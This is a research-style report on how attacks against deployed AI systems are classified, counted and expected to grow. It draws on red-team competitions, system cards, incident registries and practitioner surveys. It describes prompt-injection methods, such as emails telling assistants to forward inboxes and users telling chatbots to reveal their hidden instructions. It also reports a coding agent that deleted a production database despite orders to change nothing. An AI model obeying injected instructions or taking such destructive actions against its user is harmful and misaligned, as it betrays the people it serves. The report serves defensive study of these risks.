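# Attacks on deployed AI systems: how much they are expected to grow, and how well anyone can tell

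## Kinds of attack on AI systems and what it means to count them

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, leak information or stop working, or to copy it. Spammers have been trying to get past automated filters for decades, but research on such attacks, known as adversarial machine learning, took off after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. Since about 2020, security practitioners have predicted that attacks would multiply as companies built AI into more of their products, yet few attacks outside the laboratory have been recorded. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of experts from industry, government and universities. The participants knew of some real attacks, though most examples came from research settings, and they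 shared the expectation that attacks would become more frequent. Testing that expectation requires defining an attack and deciding what to count.

### The main kinds of attack

The usual reference for definitions is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs, to extract private information or, with generative AI, to get around the limits its owner has set on its use.

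**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In one well-known demonstration, black and white stickers on a road sign caused a vision system to misread it. Real cases tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of the attackers had used the optimisation methods that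 dominate the academic literature, so a search for only those methods would have missed all 100 examples.

**Poisoning** means tampering with a model's data or weights so that it later behaves badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations with users, who corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Microsoft then took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. A subtler form, the backdoor, leaves the model working normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

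**Model extraction** means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. A start-up might send a million sentences to a rival's paid translation service and train its own translator on the translations. NIST defines model extraction a little differently, as any attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that exact recovery is impossible, so an attacker can at best get a different model that performs about as well.

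**Membership inference** means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital publishes a model trained on patients with a rare disease, someone who has a neighbour's medical record can learn the neighbour's diagnosis by establishing that the model was trained on it. The simplest method works because models make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. The attacker submits the record, which looks to the hospital like an ordinary query, and concludes that it was in the training set if the error falls below a threshold.

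**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model act against the intentions of those who deployed it. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print the confidential text its owner wrote for it. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads, and the victim is usually the user. For example, an email might contain an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. The danger is greater with an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it browse, run code, send messages or make payments, because an agent can carry out the planted instructions.

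**Supply-chain tampering** targets the software libraries, datasets and models that developers take from others to build a system. Many public training sets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pictures or text there before the next developer downloads them. This also counts as poisoning, because it produces a poisoned model, so the counts for each type of attack can add up to more than the number of events.

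**Ordinary break-ins** to the servers and accounts that run AI require no knowledge of machine learning. A thief who guesses an administrator's password can copy the model's weights or run up a large computing bill. Vassilev and colleagues leave these break-ins to traditional cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. That boundary is sensible for a taxonomy of techniques but suits a count of attacks less well, because a company whose model is stolen has lost it whichever method the thief used, and two counts that draw the boundary differently will not agree.

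### Attacks using AI, accidents and demonstrations

A criminal who has a language model write phishing emails is using AI to attack people. The model works as its user wishes, and the victim may not own any AI. News stories and databases often group such events with attacks on AI systems. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compared nine collections of incidents and vulnerabilities, in a table updated to July 2026, and marked separately whether each covers AI security and offensive use of AI. Five of the nine cover both, including the largest, an OECD monitor with more than 16,600 entries, so the total in any of those five could rise entirely because of deepfake scams, without any increase in attacks on AI systems.

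Some events involve both attacks on AI and attacks using AI. The deepfakes held up to ID.me's cameras used AI to attack an AI system. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, is an attack on the model's restrictions, and the NIST taxonomy counts it under "misuse enablement". If the user then uses the output to hack a bank, the hack is an attack using AI. The workable rule is to classify each step by its target.

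Accidents are the other large group to set aside. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Real data disappeared, but nobody had attacked anything. A month earlier researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in the message. That flaw, known as EchoLeak, was a true attack technique with no documented victim. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, use the pair to show why a single heading of "incidents" misleads. They catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems from 2022 to 2026 and recorded how each became public:

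| How the event became public | Records | With real harm to someone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Fewer than a quarter of the records concern attacks or attempts that someone observed in the field. Employees of a company that sells security products for agents compiled the catalogue, and they declare this as a conflict of interest, but the small share of observed attacks is a reason for less alarm.

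The definitions in use do not always separate these groups. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. They say elsewhere that the presence of an attacker separates security incidents from ethical ones, but their formal definition does not mention an attacker, so a server failure that cut off a hospital's diagnostic model could satisfy it. The definition also excludes attacks that do no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, includes near-harms, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that, across the field, some definitions include potential harm and others leave it out.

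Intent is sometimes unclear even when the facts are known. Musser and colleagues describe a person who wears sunglasses to make themselves harder for a face-recognition system to identify. This technically meets the definition of evasion, but people also wear sunglasses because of the sun, so a camera operator who logged every pair as an attack would report far too many.

### What "attacks are growing" can mean

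The sentence "attacks on AI are growing" has at least four meanings. Attackers may be making more attempts, an attempt being one try, whether or not it works. More of the attempts may be succeeding. More incidents may be reaching the record, an incident being an event that someone has recognised and recorded as harm or compromise. Or the incidence may be rising, meaning the number of attacks in a period divided by the number of systems exposed to them. These can move in different directions in the same year. A simple product connects them:

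recorded incidents = systems exposed × attempts per system × success rate × share recognised × share made public

Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems, attackers try each one 20 times in a year, and 1% of the attempts work. That makes 200,000 attempts and 2,000 successes. If the owners recognise 10% of the successes as attacks, they know of 200. If 10% of those become public, there are 20 public records for the year.

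| Invented case | Systems | Attempts per system | Successes (1% of attempts) | Recognised | Made public | Records | Successes per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Owners get better at noticing | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 60 | 0.2 |
| The same, with twice the systems | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 60 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the number of recorded incidents triples although attackers have done nothing new. In the third, the number of systems also doubles while successes stay at 2,000, so the risk to any one system halves even though recorded incidents triple. This assumes that attackers spread the same 200,000 attempts over more systems. The same 2,000 successes and 60 recorded incidents could also come from 20 attempts per system with a success rate of 0.5%, in which case attackers would have doubled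 their attempts and defenders would have offset the increase.

The count can also stay flat while attacks increase. If attempts per system double from the starting year while the share made public falls from 10% to 5%, there are 4,000 successes but still 20 records. Because the five links multiply, a 15% rise in each is enough to double the count.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with three factors: how likely people are to observe and report harm, how widely systems are deployed, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Its clearest example is driverless cars. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, about 1.9 times as many. The paper estimates that the distance driven grew to about 3.3 times its 2024 level, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes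 per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation. With rough allowances for error, the paper gives a 91% probability that exposure rose while the crash rate fell.

Cars are an easy case, however, because the law requires companies to report these crashes, so the last two links of the chain change little from year to year, and nobody is trying to cause the crashes in secret. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks that use AI and on deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend. They write that attackers "declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported." The same obstacle applies to attacks on AI systems.

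Their partial remedy is to compare two periods using the same source, because a constant bias cancels out. A database that records 1% of events in both years gets the growth rate right even though both totals are far too low. The remedy fails when the bias changes, as in the second row of the table, and there are good reasons to think it does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing trends in the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes any single incident less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, in which case the growth in records would be an underestimate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate a real change in risk from a burst of attention. It also corrects for reporting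 delays, which can last months and make the latest months in a database look quieter than they were.

A count of attacks also depends on what is treated as one incident. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, about four reports for each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate events and merged them into 487. Their registry treats a malware campaign with thousands of victims as one record, and a single deleted database as one record too. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, which is just as hard to choose. A chatbot with 100 million users could count as one exposed system or 100 million, and for an agent that reads the web, the number of pages it opens may be a better measure of exposure to indirect prompt injection. *When Compliance Data Masquerades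 as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system with more users has more opportunities to fail where someone can see it, so choosing a denominator is part of deciding what to measure.

### Which link each kind of evidence can observe

Estimates of how many AI systems are exposed to attack come from sales and usage figures, which companies publish selectively. Economic arguments suggest that wider use and larger rewards should bring more attempted attacks, but they don't provide an estimate of how many.

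Controlled tests measure the success rate well, because researchers know how many attempts they made, but only for the attacks and systems they chose. A test in which 60% of injections work does not show whether anyone outside the laboratory is attempting them.

Attempted attacks leave traces on the web and in the records of companies that run or protect AI systems. Web scans can find instructions planted for AI systems to read, but can't show whether any system read or obeyed them. Telemetry, the records that a provider or security firm collects automatically from systems it runs or protects, gives a better measure of attempts because the provider can divide the attacks it flags by its total traffic to get a rate. But the provider counts only what its detectors flag, so a better detector can raise the count even if attacks haven't increased, as better recognition does in the invented example.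 Honeypots, decoy systems put online to record attacks, avoid part of this problem because they have no legitimate users to distinguish from attackers. They suit break-ins and automated probing, but not membership inference attacks, because a decoy holds no real patient data for an attacker to learn about.

Recognition is the link with the least direct evidence. Vassilev and colleagues list detecting an attack in progress among the field's open problems and cite a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them. Musser and colleagues add that many security teams lack the machine-learning expertise to notice such attacks, and that their employers may lack a reason to disclose them. The share of attacks recognised must also differ greatly by type. Tay's corruption was visible to everyone on Twitter within a day, whereas a well-made backdoor or a slow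 model extraction may never be noticed, so any record will overrepresent the conspicuous kinds.

Surveys can uncover incidents that organisations recognised but did not make public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and presents its results as the first published estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered. Surveys still miss attacks that organisations did not recognise, and their results depend on what respondents call an attack. The practitioners in this study tended to conflate attacks with failures that involved no malicious intent.

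Incident databases record only what is left at the end of the chain, after every filter has acted. They rely heavily on the press, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that this makes them over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They also rely on a few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so the trend could shift because one volunteer changed jobs. Expert rankings, such as the list of risks published by the security non-profit OWASP, don't measure any link in the chain directly. They combine experts' impressions of all five links, usually with a judgement of how much damage each attack would do.

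## Why attacks are expected to grow: incentives, exposure and controlled tests

The argument that attacks will multiply has four premises. Companies are deploying more AI systems, which would expose more systems to attack. Many of the new systems hold data or powers that a thief would want, and automation makes each attack cheaper, so each system would face more attempts. Attacks that researchers already know still work, so some of those attempts would succeed. Some of these premises have much better support than others, and most of the measurement concerns whether known attacks still work.

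### Exposure, value and cost

Deployment is the least disputed reason to expect more attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with AI agents. But these figures don't show how many agents can reach anything worth stealing, since an experiment can mean a few employees trying an agent on made-up data.

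Companies sell or plan agents that handle medical records, shopping, software repositories and home automation, so researchers now test agents in all of these areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. The company adds that an attacker does not need to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

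However, harm to the victim is a poor guide to the attacker's profit. In one scenario built by Dziemian and colleagues, a planted instruction makes an email agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The user could lose a lot of money, but the attacker earns nothing unless they are competing for the contract. People who argue that attacks will grow often list what agents could be made to do, but only some of those actions would interest a criminal.

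Attacks are clearly easy to copy, but finding new ones automatically has been harder. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known algorithm that makes 256,000 queries to the model, 512 at each of 500 steps, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nasr and colleagues judged the existing automated attacks on language models slow and expensive, and wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed them. Automation has improved since then. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, now sells an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains against older Claude models and then runs unchanged against the newest ones.

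### What an attacker would choose

A simple formula shows how the premises combine:

return per attempt = success rate × value of a success − cost of an attempt

In an invented example, an attack on an AI agent works once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs the attacker $0.05, and a success is worth $200. The average return per attempt is 0.001 × $200 − $0.05, or $0.15. If a criminal can earn $0.20 per attempt from an ordinary fraud that involves no AI, they will stay with the fraud, even though attacking the agent is profitable. If the agent then gains the power to make payments, so that a success is worth $1,000, the average return rises to $0.95 and the criminal will switch to attacking the agent.

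| Invented case | Success rate | Value | Cost | Return per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without payment powers | 0.1% | $200 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| The same, with attempts costing nothing | 0.1% | $200 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Agent with payment powers | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| The same, attacked by hand | 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 | −$4.00 |
| The same, automated but better defended | 0.02% | $1,000 | $0.05 | $0.15 |

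Automation matters a great deal when it replaces $5 of skilled labour with $0.05 of computing. Once an attempt costs only a few cents, further savings hardly help, and even free attempts on the $200 agent would only match the ordinary fraud. The criminal's choice then depends on the value of a success and the success rate. At $0.05 an attempt, a success worth $250 would match the fraud. Defenders of the $1,000 agent would have to cut the success rate by three quarters, to 0.025%, to make attacking it no more profitable than the fraud.

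The formula leaves out startup costs. Suppose the criminal must first spend $75,000 on a tool. Attacking the agent with payment powers earns $0.75 more per attempt than the fraud, so the tool pays for itself only after 100,000 attempts. At one attempt per agent, the tool is a bad investment if there are 10,000 such agents in the world and a very good one if there are a million. Attacks could therefore stay rare for years and then grow quickly without any change in technique. This also makes the economic argument hard to refute, because a quiet year fits it about as well as a busy one. The argument gives reason to expect growth under certain conditions, but estimating the rate would require real values for the formula's terms, which criminals do not publish.

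### The objection that real attackers use simpler methods

The main counter-argument rests on the comparison with ordinary fraud. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers choose the method that takes the least money and effort, which is seldom one from research papers. Gradients are calculations of which small changes to an input would most alter a model's answer. An attacker who has the model, or a good copy of it, can use them to build an adversarial example. The researchers came from universities and from companies including Meta and the security firm Norton, and they drew on cases from industry.

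The best known of these is the phishing detector whose 100 evasive pages appear in the NIST taxonomy. The detector was a commercial product made up of several image classifiers. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and sent human analysts the 9,174 it could not classify with confidence. Two researchers read about half of these to collect the 100 evasive pages, which were about 2% of what they read. The rest were mostly pages unlike anything in the training data, such as those with a new logo. Of the 100, 25 restyled the impersonated company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the image and 16 left the name out, with some pages combining several tricks. Phishers had been using similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

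Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that some attackers had used gradients, since the only sure way to find out would be to ask them. The sample is also biased towards their conclusion because it came from pages that confused the detector. A skilfully optimised page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would never have reached the analysts. The sample also covers only one detector in one month, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about attackers. Still, the pages show that crude methods worked often enough for criminals to use them, and criminals whose crude methods work have little reason to switch to refined ones.

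Their description of Facebook's spam defences gives another reason. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, then checks on the account, then checks on its pattern of activity, before a model judges the content of the post. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many academic attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, so cannot easily learn from the failure.

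The paper also questions how researchers measure the resources an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries to the detectors, but they waited to see how their rivals did and made their last submission on day 42. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers who count only queries would conclude that the winners' attack took the least effort. In a talk on the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) said that only three of the 88 papers they had reviewed gave a cost in dollars, and that none had counted human effort.

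Later work on traditional classifiers has mostly agreed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, where an outsider can neither see the model nor query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues in partial reply that an attacker could use trial and error instead of gradients, changing a file at random and keeping whichever version works best. The absence of attackers who compute gradients would then be poor evidence that the classifier is safe.

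Language models weaken the objection much more. Apruzzese and colleagues were writing about classifiers, and attacking those models directly usually took some expertise. An attacker can try to hijack a language model with a paragraph of ordinary prose, so attacking the model may now be the easiest way to reach the goal. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient methods were still unreliable against language models, and recommended attacks that work directly on the text. Attackers still prefer methods that take less effort, but this no longer implies that attacks on AI will be rare.

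Two points still support the sceptics. First, an attack written in plain language can still be hard to invent. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one person wrote all 63 of the near-identical texts. Others could copy such a text with almost no effort, but they would first have to obtain it. Second, attackers can still choose not to target AI. If a stolen password or a fraudulent invoice pays better than a hijacked agent, they have little reason to hijack the agent, as with the $200 agent.

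### Whether known attacks still work

The largest controlled test is a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 leading models, whose names were concealed. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

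The paper itself reports a success rate of 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for direct attacks. The organisers also ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With a single query, these attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the target rules, depending on the model, and after ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. Those figures are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that had already worked.

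Dziemian and colleagues describe a second competition, which covered only indirect injection and set a harder task. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called software tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

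The rates of 3.4% and 3.2%, measured a year apart, cannot show a trend because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all differed. Unlike real attackers, participants in the later competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. Gray Swan now holds the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and mentions a new public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

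Defences have worked less well than their developers had hoped. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attackers' success rates close to zero, using attacks adapted to each one. In one automated method, a language model proposed variations on an attack, a program scored them, and the best went forward to the next round. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that reworded or marked the model's instructions had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but the adapted search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter tested still let through 71% of attacks.

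The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. In a subset of scenarios that allowed a comparison, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. But the study assumes an attacker with a large computing budget, because its aim was to find out whether anyone could break each defence at all. It gives a success rate for the attacker's formula but no cost. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be the majority.

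### Results in developers' system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted in its competitions. Single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. For most other rival models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The test excluded models that had been targets in the competitions because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

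On this evidence, old attacks have largely stopped working against the best-defended model but still work quite well against many others. But Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed list of attacks can give false reassurance, and its own results with Shade support this. Gray Swan ran two versions of the tool against coding agents in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had trained longer and on more varied attacks. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes added, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

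| Model (reasoning before it answers) | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when a newer attacker was used, with no change to the model. The success rates in system cards therefore depend on the attacker as well as the product. Anthropic considers the test with the newer attacker far more favourable to the attack than real conditions, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. In the results for Fable 5.1, none of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that the model answered itself. The weak point was a filter for hacking-related requests, a safeguard against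 a different danger, which diverted some queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that older model.

Success rates also depend on the agent's task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. In a web browsing test with 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts worked against the model alone, and none worked against the product with its strongest safeguards on. With those safeguards on, the product's customers face a far smaller risk than the coding results suggest, at least from the attacks that Anthropic tried.

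Improvement has not been steady. The Norwegian research institute Simula published a review of the previous card. It found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, a decline that Anthropic had reported under a reassuring headline. Fable 5.1 then matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of Anthropic's injection tests. Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

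Developers do not all publish comparable figures. VentureBeat reported that the testing firm Promptfoo's attempts to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card for the model, according to the same article, gave no equivalent measurement. Jailbreaking differs from injection, but persistence helps attackers with both.

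### Why repetition matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and 69 attempts are enough for an even chance. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is only about 10% after 100 attempts but reaches 63% after 1,000. This is why developers whose systems have low attack success rates still treat prompt injection as unsolved. An agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, so a rate that sounds negligible for one document can be serious over a month.

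Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula then exaggerates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks:

| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Scenarios differ in difficulty, which explains much of the gap. If half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack and the other half are vulnerable, the attack will never succeed on more than 50% of the tasks, however often the attacker tries. The older Shade results show the same pattern. If every attempt had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken Opus 5 at least once in nearly all of the 40 coding scenarios, but Shade succeeded in 27. Applying the formula to an average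 rate therefore gives an upper limit on what repeated attempts can achieve, and the true figure may be much lower.

Attackers can also repeat an attack against one company or spread their attempts across many. Someone who attacks the same company 100 times gives its security staff 100 chances to notice, as Anthropic points out. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies gives each company only one chance, and can expect about ten successes if the success rate is 1%. Neither kind of repetition improves the average return per attempt in the attacker's formula, so an attack that makes a loss on average still makes a loss when repeated.

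### Duplicate attacks and missing attempts

Test data often contain many copies of the same attack. A participant who finds a text that works has good reason to submit it again, particularly where the rules reward the number of successes, as some of the prizes in the 2025 competition did. Suppose that participants try 1,000 different texts and 10 work, a success rate of 1%. If one participant then submits a winning text another 90 times and it works each time, the recorded rate rises to 9.2% (100 successes in 1,090 attempts), although nobody has found a new attack. Repeated failures distort the rate downward.

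Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this by using digital fingerprints to find and remove identical texts wherever the model and the scenario were also the same. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, so near-copies stayed in the data, including many variations on a single strategy. The researchers saw no obviously right way to remove them. Discarding every copy also has a drawback, because models respond with some randomness. Many successful attacks failed when the team replayed them against the same model. Repeated runs of one text are needed to measure how reliably it works, but they shouldn't count as separate discoveries.

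Even a perfectly cleaned success rate does not measure how often anyone attacks. The organisers of a test set the number of attempts or pay for them. Prize money came to about 10 cents per attempt in the 2025 competition and about 15 cents in the later one. Those 1.8 million attempts in a month reflect what the sponsors offered and how much the participants enjoyed the game. Tests of whether models follow instructions found on real web pages are closer to actual conditions, but they too start from an attack that someone has already planted.

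## What practitioners report and expect in surveys

Surveys of people who build and run AI systems can pick up real-world attacks that never reached the press. The share of respondents who report an attack, breach or incident ranges from under 4% to 77%, depending on the survey. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the surveys counted and whom they reached.

### What companies feared in 2020

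Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), one of the earliest studies. At each organisation they spoke to a developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security, though in small organisations one person sometimes held both roles. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

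| Attack that would affect the organisation most | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (extraction) | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

Each organisation could name only one attack, although the published counts add up to 29. A zero means that no organisation put the attack first, though some respondents may still have worried about it. The question also asked about damage rather than likelihood. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came top because people remembered the chatbot Tay, which one financial technology company mentioned when explaining its choice. Only two organisations chose adversarial examples. In the second half of that year, ID.me was detecting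 tens of thousands of attempts to fool its face checks.

All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the ones they needed to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives a similar figure, 25 of 28.) One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Organisations in this position can say what they want to protect, but they are poorly placed to know whether anyone is attacking it.

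### The first attempt at a count

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners directly about their own experience of attacks. They recruited 139 unpaid participants, first through personal contacts and then by joining online communities for machine-learning practitioners and sending direct messages. One of these communities had formed around a toolkit for testing models against attacks, and 29% of the participants said they had some knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little about the subject, had never been exposed to it or thought it irrelevant to their work. These details suggest that the sample leaned towards people with attacks to report.

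In another respect, the sample leaned in the opposite direction. Only about 50 of the 139 participants said their organisation had models in production. Many of the others were still developing models or considering how to use them, so they had little for an outsider to attack. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, and the researchers thought this might have led them to underestimate how often attacks occur.

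The anonymous questionnaire opened with a free-text question about security challenges, before naming any attack. It then asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" The question covered circumventions from any time in the past. Participants who answered yes gave the number of circumventions and described the most severe one.

Twenty-four practitioners (17.3%) said they had seen an attack on AI, but their descriptions did not support that figure.

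| What the participant described | Participants | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| All who said yes | 24 | 17.3% |

Only five of the 139 participants (3.6%) described attacks on machine learning, and some of those are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two cases, the count falls to three, or 2.2%. In the third evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the clearer of the two poisoning cases, employees of a partner company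 who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The participant who reported the other case wrote only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs.

With so few cases, chance matters a great deal, and a standard 95% confidence interval for five out of 139 runs from about 1.5% to 8%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Grosse and colleagues recruited English speakers, mostly in Europe and the United States, through networks available to them. The interval is therefore only a rough guide to the true figure, since it would not correct for a sample with too many security enthusiasts or too many people without a working product.

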